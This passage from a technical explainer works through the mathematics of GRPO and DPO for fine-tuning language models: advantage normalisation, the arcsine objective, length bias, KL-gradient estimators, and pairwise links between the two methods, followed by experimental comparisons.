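Because of this normalisation, adding a constant to every reward in a group or multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the advantages. This is convenient with a reward model, whose scores have no natural unit, but normalising also discards information about how much better one response was than another. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so scores of 0.501 and 0.499 have the same effect as scores of 10 and 0.

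Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and a checker marks two answers correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.732, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.577. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.732 = 6 × 0.577. Some implementations, such as the one in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. This changes the advantages to +1.620 and −0.540.

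If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives 0/0, which implementations treat as zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, replaces such groups.

The example generalises to any group with 0/1 rewards. Let p̂ be the fraction of correct answers. The mean is p̂ and the variance is p̂(1 − p̂), so, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, correct and incorrect answers have advantages of

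A⁺ = (1 − p̂)/√(p̂(1 − p̂)) = √((1 − p̂)/p̂)

A⁻ = −p̂/√(p̂(1 − p̂)) = −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Correct answers | std(r) | A⁺ | A⁻ | A⁺ without division | A⁻ without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.646 | −0.378 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.732 | −0.577 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 6 | 0.433 | 0.577 | −1.732 | 0.250 | −0.750 |
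| 7 | 0.331 | 0.378 | −2.646 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage and a rare failure a large negative one, with or without division by the standard deviation. The division multiplies every advantage by 2 when the group splits evenly and by about 3 when one answer differs from the rest.

### The full objective

The checker or reward model usually scores only the finished response, so GRPO gives every token in response i the same advantage, A_i. This follows from the policy gradient, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. As a result, a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake. Shao and colleagues also tried using a reward model that scores each reasoning step. They normalised the step scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from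 that point on.

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old. GRPO follows PPO in correcting for this with a probability ratio for each token:

ρ_{i,t} = π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t}) / π_old(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

Here y_{i,t} is token t of response i, and y_{i,<t} is everything before it. The objective multiplies each token's advantage by its ratio. When the policies are equal, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is ∇ log π_θ, so the first update follows the policy gradient. In later updates the correction is only approximate. An exact one would multiply together the ratios of the current token and all earlier ones. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), using one token's ratio accepts some bias in return for much lower variance. (A later method,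 GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response.)

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far on the evidence of one batch. Each token contributes

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy. If its advantage is positive, the reward term stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.6, because the clipped expression is then constant. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.4. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have lowered a positive-advantage token to 0.3, the unclipped expression is the smaller one, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

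With these pieces, the objective that Shao and colleagues maximise is

J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_{i,t} } ]

D_{i,t} = u_{i,t} − log u_{i,t} − 1,  u_{i,t} = π_ref(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t}) / π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

The outer average is over prompts and groups of responses from π_old, |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and D_{i,t} estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. PPO for language models normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO makes the penalty a separate term so that it doesn't complicate the advantage calculation. In their main run, Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and made only one update per batch, so the ratios were 1 and clipping had no effect.

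### The arcsine objective

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, responses are sampled from the current policy, and there is no KL penalty or clipping. If GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, the expected update for a prompt is exactly (G − 1)/G × ∇p, where G is the group size and p is the prompt's pass rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms. Training therefore raises the average pass rate.

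Now add the division. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then

E[ (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The p in the numerator is a baseline, so its contribution averages to zero, and E[ r ∇ log π_θ ] is ∇p by the policy gradient formula. The right-hand side is itself the gradient of a familiar function, because

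d/dp ( 2 arcsin √p ) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts. Davis and Recht derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), as do *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). The result applies to on-policy data. *Advantage Shaping* notes that it doesn't follow directly from the clipped objective, which averages over the old policy's responses.

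The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives the most weight to improvements on very hard and very easy prompts. Raising a pass rate from 0% to 5% adds 0.451 to the objective, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds 0.100, even though both changes add the same amount to the average pass rate. The weight on a small improvement, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

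∇p is usually small when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so these prompts don't necessarily produce the largest updates, even with the division by the standard deviation. If each prompt had its own log-odds parameter, ∇p would be p(1 − p). A prompt with a 5% success rate would then produce an update 19% as large as one with a 50% success rate without the division, and 44% as large with it.

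Groups of ordinary size also weaken the effect, because a group of eight often contains no correct answer to a hard prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight gives on average 54% of the large-group update, which reduces the weight from 4.6 to about 2.5. At a pass rate of 50%, it gives 93%, and the weight falls from 2 to about 1.9. Davis and Recht's exact formula for groups of finite size G implies that the weight approaches √(G − 1) as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. This limit is 2.6 for G = 8 and 7.9 for G = 64, so larger groups change the objective as well as reducing noise.

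Davis and Recht show that other common algorithms maximise different increasing functions of p. Training the model to imitate only its correct answers, averaged over the correct ones in each group, approximately maximises log p, which favours hard prompts even more strongly. Dividing the centred rewards by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

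They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of the functions rank policies in the same order when there is only one prompt, and they have the same optimum over many prompts if the network can answer every prompt correctly. The choice of function matters when training stops early or the network can't solve every prompt, as in nearly all real training runs. It then depends partly on which prompts the developer most wants to improve.

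### Length and difficulty biases

Liu and colleagues object to both divisors in the GRPO objective. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to extreme prompts, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Dividing by the response length, |y_i|, creates a length bias.

The policy gradient sums the contributions of a response's tokens, whereas GRPO averages them. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, each with an advantage of −0.577. GRPO then pushes down the probability of each token in the longer answer only a tenth as strongly as in the shorter one, so the policy learns to prefer longer wrong answers. It also learns to prefer shorter correct answers, because GRPO pushes up the probability of their tokens more strongly.

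DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly after pretraining, and the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias could explain some of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They also found the bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked. Each divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

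Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the standard deviation and replaces |y_i| with a constant, such as the maximum response length. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH dataset. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. Accuracy was about the same, so the experiment supports the claim about length but gives little reason to expect better answers. It also changed both divisors at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

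Later work supports the explanation of the length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar effect in a simpler imitation-style method, where training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO's correction. The performance pattern was the same with the correction, so the length bias didn't explain it.

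The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that removing this division shrinks the advantages. When one answer's reward differs from the rest, the advantages shrink by a factor of about 3 in a group of eight and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A comparison at a fixed learning rate can therefore mix the effect of changing the objective with the effect of changing the step size. Retuning the learning rate removes only part of the difference, because the factor depends on how the rewards split within each group.

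Extra weight on hard prompts may also be useful. Bay and Yearick used Llama 3.1 8B's pass rates to measure the difficulty of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. If every prompt had its own parameter and groups were very large, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update with division by the standard deviation and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with 6,000 such prompts and groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO.

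The simulation had no language model, and learning one problem couldn't help or harm another. Dividing by the standard deviation also at least doubles every step for a given learning rate, so part of GRPO's lead may reflect faster training. Still, the simulation shows that a "bias" relative to the average pass rate can speed up learning on hard problems.

DeepSeek itself has since adopted half of the fix. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation, but the objective still averages over each response's tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the same recipe gives different results in three popular software libraries because they average over tokens differently by default. A result for "GRPO" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which divisors the code used.

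### The KL term

GRPO estimates its penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), using only the tokens that the policy sampled. The obvious estimate for each token is −log u, where u = π_ref/π_θ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This is correct on average, but it is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. GRPO therefore adds u − 1. Under the policy, u averages Σ π_θ × π_ref/π_θ = 1, so the added term averages zero and the estimate remains unbiased. The new estimate is generally less noisy, and it can't be negative because log u is never greater than u − 1.

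Training, however, uses the gradient of the estimate rather than its value. To keep the algebra short, treat the whole response as a single token. Automatic differentiation holds the sampled response fixed and gives

∇D = (1 − u) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

The average of ∇ log π_θ under the policy is zero, so only the other part remains:

E[ ∇D ] = −Σ_y π_ref(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ∇ KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

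The code reports an unbiased estimate of one divergence but updates the weights along the gradient of the other, in which the two models have swapped places. Changing the weights also changes which responses the policy samples, and differentiating D for a fixed response ignores that change. Vojnovic and Yun derived this result in February 2025. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) also derives it, and adds that if the loss used −log u alone, its gradient would average zero and the penalty would do nothing. All of GRPO's regularisation therefore comes from the u − 1 term, which was included to reduce noise.

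The penalty therefore leads to a different policy from the one that DPO targets. Leave out the division by the standard deviation for a moment. Maximising E[r] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π) means that r(x, y) + β π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x) must have the same value, λ, for every response. This gives

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / ( λ − r(x, y) )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO's target, π*, multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) instead. In the earlier three-response example, only C has a reward of 1, and its reference probability is 0.2. The two penalties give C the following probabilities:

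| β | Penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | Penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |
| 0.04 | above 0.9999999 | 0.968 |

The difference is negligible at β = 0.5, but at small values of β the swapped penalty keeps far more probability on the wrong answers. This is because KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit as the policy's probability of any one of them approaches zero. In small simulations, Tang and Munos found that training with GRPO's estimator approached the policy favoured by the swapped penalty rather than π*.

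Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, restoring the division is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. As the policy settles on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens. With two possible answers, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% at β = 0.04. This holds however small its probability under the reference model, provided it isn't zero. Their analysis describes where training would settle, but a real run might never sample such an unlikely answer.

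The standard correction is to multiply D by the ratio ρ before differentiating. With fresh responses, ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇ log π_θ, so the product rule gives

∇(ρD) = D ∇ log π_θ + ∇D = (u − log u − 1 + 1 − u) ∇ log π_θ = −log u × ∇ log π_θ

The average of this is exactly the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun proposed the correction, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes its use in training a large model. The DeepSeek team also adopted it to avoid very large gradient weights. If a sampled token has a probability of 10% under the reference model and 0.01% under the policy, u is 1,000, and the gradient's weight is −999 before the correction and −6.9 after it. The team reports that such large weights make updates noisy, which gradually degrades the model's outputs and destabilises training.

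The correction is incomplete for real responses, which have many tokens. Tang and Munos point out that a penalty computed token by token ignores how each token affects the KL divergence at later tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that weighting by each token's ratio gives the right gradient only for the token-level divergence. With stale data, a correct gradient for the whole response requires the whole response's ratio, which is very noisy for long responses.

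Another option is to put the penalty back into the reward, as PPO does, by subtracting β log(π_θ/π_ref) from it. *What Broke & Why* recommends this until libraries include the corrected estimator, and cites studies in which the in-reward penalty did much better than GRPO's version on tests unlike the training data. It reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still used the uncorrected estimator as of November 2026. None of this affects recipes that set β to zero, and the DeepSeek team found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

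Even with a corrected KL term, GRPO's target differs from DPO's. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that, with an exact KL penalty, each round of GRPO multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(A/β). The advantages depend on the previous round's pass rate, so the target changes as the policy improves. If the objective also drops the standard deviation, the advantages reduce to ordinary rewards times (G − 1)/G, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((1 − 1/G) r/β). This is DPO's π* with β larger by a factor of G/(G − 1), or about 14% for groups of eight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes both changes, so its version of GRPO comes close to the shared objective, apart from the length divisor and the token-by-token penalty.

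## How the two updates are related

DPO and GRPO are derived very differently, but their gradients are similar. Each is a weighted sum of the gradients of responses' log-probabilities, with positive weights for good responses and negative weights for bad ones.

### A common form

Shao and colleagues wrote the gradients of several training methods in a single form:

E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t c_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ],  with (x, y) from the method's data source

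A method is then defined by where its responses come from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns that reward into the coefficient c_t. In their analysis, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Responses | Reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | SFT model or current policy | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | SFT model | Answer check | βσ(−h) if chosen, −βσ(−h) if rejected |
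| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | Advantage from the value network |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | A_i + β(u − 1) |

Here h is the DPO margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. (Shao and colleagues leave out the β in front of DPO's coefficient and average its gradient over tokens, which the original DPO loss doesn't do.)

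The reward can change while the algorithm stays the same, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that GRPO can even learn from comparisons. A preference model compares each response with every other response in its group, and the average result serves as the reward.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, GRPO outperformed training on correct answers alone, even when both methods sampled from the current policy. They attribute this to GRPO's coefficients, which vary in size and make wrong answers less likely. But GRPO also used a reward model, while the other method only checked whether answers were correct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficients.

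### From groups to pairs

Suppose a group of G responses contains m correct and n wrong ones, with at least one of each. Write g_i for ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x), and leave out clipping, the KL term and the division by response length for now. The advantages are √(n/m) for correct responses and −√(m/n) for wrong ones, so the GRPO update is

(1/G) [ √(n/m) Σ_correct g_i − √(m/n) Σ_wrong g_j ]

The first sum is m times the mean correct gradient, ḡ⁺, and the second is n times the mean wrong gradient, ḡ⁻. Both m√(n/m) and n√(m/n) equal √(mn), which gives

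(√(mn)/G) ( ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ ) = 1/(G√(mn)) × Σ_i Σ_j ( g_i − g_j )

where i runs over the correct responses and j over the wrong ones. GRPO never builds preference pairs, but its update is the same as if it had paired every correct response with every wrong one and given each pair a weight of 1/(G√(mn)). Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, and Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, derive versions of this result.

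If two of eight answers are correct, there are 12 pairs, each with a weight of 0.036. For other splits of a group of eight, the weights are:

| Correct answers | Pairs | Weight per pair | Total weight | Per pair, no std division | Total, no std division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.331 | 0.016 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.036 | 0.433 | 0.016 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.250 |

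The total weight, √(mn)/G, is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick therefore treat the standard deviation as the size of the update rather than only as a normaliser. Without division by the standard deviation, every pair has the same weight, 1/G², however the group splits.

For a single preference pair, DPO's update is

βσ(−h) ( g⁺ − g⁻ )

The DPO update for a pair of responses has the same direction as the GRPO update for that pair, but its weight falls as training separates the two responses, from 0.5β at a margin of 0 to 0.119β at a margin of 2. The two methods use different learning rates, so the useful comparison is how the weights vary from pair to pair, not their absolute sizes.

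GRPO's pairs don't require right-or-wrong rewards. For any rewards, the update is the sum over all pairs in the group of

(r_i − r_j)/(G² std(r)) × ( g_i − g_j )

so a pair counts in proportion to its difference in reward. A standard DPO pair records only which response was better.

### Where the shared direction breaks down

Truong and colleagues conclude from the shared directions that DPO is an alternative to GRPO that takes less compute. The algebra alone doesn't support this, because sums of the same directions with different positive weights can point in opposite directions. Suppose one pair raises a parameter by 1 and another lowers it by 2. With equal weights, the parameter goes down. But if the policy ranks the first pair wrongly and the second correctly, each by an implicit reward margin of 2, DPO gives them weights of 0.881β and 0.119β, and the parameter goes up.

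Differences in length can also make the two updates point in different directions for a single pair. The original GRPO objective divides each response's gradient by the number of tokens in that response. If the correct answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 1,000, the GRPO update follows g⁺/100 − g⁻/1,000, which isn't parallel to the DPO direction, g⁺ − g⁻. Dividing both gradients by the same constant, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the shared direction.

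*When Right Meets Wrong* shows that GRPO's objective can still be written in pairwise form with clipping, which sets an upper limit on the correct response's probability ratio and a lower limit on the wrong one's. Once the correct response reaches its limit, it stops contributing to the update, but the wrong response paired with it may continue to contribute. In DPO, the two responses always have equal and opposite coefficients.

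The updates coincide in one case. Suppose a group contains one correct and one wrong response, both freshly sampled, and the policy still equals the reference model. Without the length division, GRPO moves along ½(g⁺ − g⁻) and DPO along ½β(g⁺ − g⁻), so they differ only by the factor β, which can be included in the learning rate. After that step they diverge, partly because GRPO samples new responses and offline DPO does not.

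GRPO's updates nearly vanish on prompts the model almost always answers correctly, while DPO's remain substantial when β is small. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, each with a 50% chance under the reference model, and training raises the correct one to 99%. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × log 99, or 0.46, so DPO's weight on the stored pair has fallen by only 23%, from 0.5β to 0.387β. GRPO with groups of eight now gets a group containing both responses only 8% of the time, and its average update is about 6% of what it was at the start.

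### GRPO with two responses

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu et al.) defines a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones, and shows that both DPO and GRPO fit this definition. The definition allows almost any coefficients, so this is a weak form of equivalence. But it suggested testing whether GRPO needs groups of 16, since DPO works with one good and one bad response per prompt.

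Averaged over the partner response, the advantage in a group of two is r − p, where r is the right-or-wrong reward (1 or 0) and p is the pass rate. Wu and colleagues use this result to answer the usual objection that two rewards are far too few to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. In a single pair, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one answer is right and the other wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the rewards appear not to be normalised. But a correct answer has an advantage of 1 only if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 only if its partner is right, which happens with probability p. The expected advantage is therefore 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one, which is r − p in both cases. In a large group, the advantage is (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)).

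The difference is a scaling factor that varies between prompts, so it changes the objective. With two responses, GRPO's expected update for a prompt with pass rate p is exactly ∇p, so it maximises the average pass rate, whereas GRPO with large groups maximises the arcsine objective. Two-response GRPO's objective is therefore closer to Dr. GRPO's than to DPO's.

DPO weights prompts differently again. Suppose a developer samples from the current policy and builds one pair per prompt from a random correct and a random wrong response, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for mathematics. The mean gradient is ∇p/p over correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones, so the expected difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of the log-odds of a correct answer. When the policy still equals the reference model, the methods compare as follows:

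| Update | Expected gradient for a prompt | Weight on ∇p at p = 5%, relative to p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | ∇p | 1 |
| GRPO, large G | ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) | 2.3 |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | (β/2) ∇p / (p(1 − p)) | 5.3 |

DPO gives hard prompts extra weight because its dataset contains one pair for every prompt, however rare the correct answers were. If the model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, GRPO with two responses gets one correct and one incorrect answer less than 10% of the time. The other groups are ties, which count as zeros in the average. Discarding ties and refilling the batch would give GRPO the same weighting as DPO. With either method, a prompt contributes nothing if the developer's samples contain no correct answer.

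To test small groups, Wu and colleagues trained three models on about 7,500 problems, taken from either the MATH dataset or a larger one called DAPO-Math, for ten passes each. The averages below cover five mathematics tests, with 32 attempts per question:

| Model and training set | Before | G = 2 | G = 16 | Hours, G = 2 | Hours, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
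| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Groups of two used an eighth as many responses as groups of 16 and took between a sixth and a quarter of the time. They kept most of the gain, but the paper's description of the two as "on par" is slightly generous, because groups of 16 scored higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons between individual tests.

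The runs also differed in more than group size. The runs with two responses per prompt used 256 prompts per batch instead of 32, to keep 512 responses in every batch, and their learning rate was eight times higher. Using more prompts per batch is part of the proposal because it reduces the noise from small groups, but the experiment therefore doesn't show what happens if a developer changes only G.

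Wu and colleagues argue that, given the same total number of responses, many small groups are as likely as a few large ones to find a correct answer to a hard question. Their main experiment didn't keep that total the same, because over ten passes each problem got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16. If the pass rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

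The argument so far assumes that each reward only marks a response as right or wrong, and it changes with graded scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that with a group of two responses, GRPO's feedback reduces to a pairwise preference. If there are no ties, a response's expected advantage is its chance of outscoring another response minus its chance of being outscored. This is essentially IPO's win-rate reward, with the comparison responses sampled from the current policy.

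*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO's loss for two responses "essentially a DPO-style contrastive loss". But this loss lacks DPO's logistic function, so the weight on a mixed pair doesn't fall as the margin grows, and it uses a reference model only if the developer adds a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues didn't train with DPO in their main comparison. Their results show that small groups can work, which policy-gradient theory also predicts, since the expected update is ∇p.

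### Why GRPO can't be rewritten as DPO

Gaikwad proves in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. The paper represents a preference loss as a margin between two responses, which a method can modify in three ways: adding a difference of scores, multiplying by a weight, or applying an increasing function such as the logistic. Two methods are equivalent if they reduce to the same standard form. Equivalent methods rank responses identically and have the same optimum, though their gradients may differ. Of 33 methods, ten reduce to DPO's form, including DPO itself.

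For a reduction to exist, the weight may depend on the prompt but not on which responses are being compared or what else is in the group. GRPO breaks this condition. Gaikwad's example has four responses, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of a and b depend on the group:

| Group | std(r) | Advantage of a | Advantage of b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.200 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
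| a, b, c, d | 0.438 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

(The paper rounds the second standard deviation to 0.45 and gets a difference of 0.89.) Neither response has changed, yet the difference between their advantages has more than halved. The advantage of b has also changed sign, so GRPO pushes b's probability down in the small group and up in the large one. DPO's margin between a and b depends only on the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for those two responses.

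The example changes both the group's size and its contents, but the result doesn't depend on the change in size. With the group kept at four responses, raising d's reward from −0.2 to 0.3 increases the difference between a and b from 0.91 to 1.39.

The proof depends on dividing by the standard deviation. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the difference is 0.4 in every group. Gaikwad also classes RLOO as group-dependent, but its difference is G/(G − 1) times 0.4, which varies with the size of the group and not with the other rewards. Comparing many responses doesn't by itself make a method irreducible, since the paper finds that several listwise ranking losses, which also learn from more than two responses at once, do reduce to the standard form.

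Within a single group, the division only rescales the gradient, although Gaikwad describes the difference as structural rather than a rescaling. The division multiplies every pair by the same number, so the pair a–b always counts 4/3 as much as b–c. But it changes how much one group counts relative to another, and therefore which prompts dominate training.

Gaikwad cites Wu and colleagues' paper as consistent with the proof, because their result concerns the direction of each pair's contribution and the proof concerns its strength. Switching from DPO to GRPO still makes good responses more likely relative to bad ones, but it changes which pairs and prompts count most.

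### The role of the reference model

The methods also use the reference model differently. In DPO, it appears inside the logistic function and sets the baseline for the margin. It can weaken a pair's gradient but never reverse it, because σ(−h) is always positive. Only a pair with the opposite label, or updates from other prompts that change the shared weights, can move the policy back.

In GRPO, the reference model adds a separate term, β(u − 1), to the advantage A_i in each token's coefficient, and this term can reverse the direction of the update. For example, a wrong answer in a group with two correct answers out of eight has an advantage of −0.577. If β is 0.04, the coefficient for a token in that answer becomes positive once the reference model's probability for the token is more than about 15 times the policy's, and training then raises the token's probability. With the corrected KL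 term, the reference model's probability would have to be more than a million times the policy's. The penalty also acts on groups where every answer is correct, even though the reward contributes nothing to the update there.

### Losses that combine the two

A squared loss connects the methods more closely than DPO's logistic one. If r̂ is the policy's implicit reward, the optimal policy π* satisfies r̂_i − r̂_j = r_i − r_j for every pair of responses to a prompt. A developer can therefore sample a group, score it, and minimise the squared error over all its pairs:

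Σ_{i<j} [ (r̂_i − r̂_j) − (r_i − r_j) ]²

Moving against this loss's gradient gives each response a coefficient proportional to

(r_i − r̂_i) − mean(r − r̂)

On fresh responses, a loss built from DPO's implicit rewards gives the same update at every step as a version of GRPO, apart from a constant factor. This version subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does, and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. IPO is the special case of the loss with one pair of responses and a reward difference of ½.

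The squared loss can also be used with old responses, because its minimum is at π* whichever policy generated them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* similarly derives the mean-baseline version of GRPO without assuming a particular source of training data, although it recommends regularising the updates when the data are truly off-policy. The need for fresh responses therefore comes from interpreting GRPO as an estimate of the policy gradient, and a different interpretation relaxes that requirement.

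Some hybrid methods build on this overlap. GIFT uses a similar squared loss but normalises both the rewards and the implicit rewards within each group. AMIR-GRPO keeps the GRPO objective and adds a DPO-style loss on pairs ranked by reward within the group. The GRPO objective already includes these comparisons, so the added loss only changes their weights, giving more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

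## Same task, both methods: what the comparisons found

The two methods weight pairs and prompts differently, but the algebra doesn't show how much this affects a trained model's scores compared with the choice of data. Early experiments couldn't show this either, because they changed the loss and the data together.

The best-known dispute was over DPO and PPO. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that offline DPO performed worse than PPO, and Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that both studies cover only two or three algorithms. PPO's advantage could have come from using responses generated during training or a separate reward model, rather than from its loss.

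### Mathematics with an answer checker

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta came closer to separating the two by running DPO on both stored and fresh responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, they used about 261,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. They had removed proofs, because a program can't easily mark them, and multiple-choice questions, because they reward guessing.

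DPO trained on one correct-incorrect pair per prompt, while GRPO used all eight responses in each group. The team's version of GRPO was essentially Dr. GRPO, with no division by the standard deviation or response length. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, where s is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
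|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, and the four methods with refreshed responses gained between 9.8 and 11.5. The differences among those four are about as large as the standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. These come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

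Responses didn't have to be very fresh. With s = 100 and a batch size of 64, the policy trained on 6,400 examples between refreshes and still matched online DPO.

The mathematics runs don't isolate the effect of freshness, however, because the reference model changed too. The semi-online and online DPO runs replaced the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, while the offline run kept the original. Replacing the reference model weakens the constraint that β imposes, so the later policies could also move further from the starting model. GRPO kept its reference model fixed, but with a β of only 0.001.

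### Chat with a reward model

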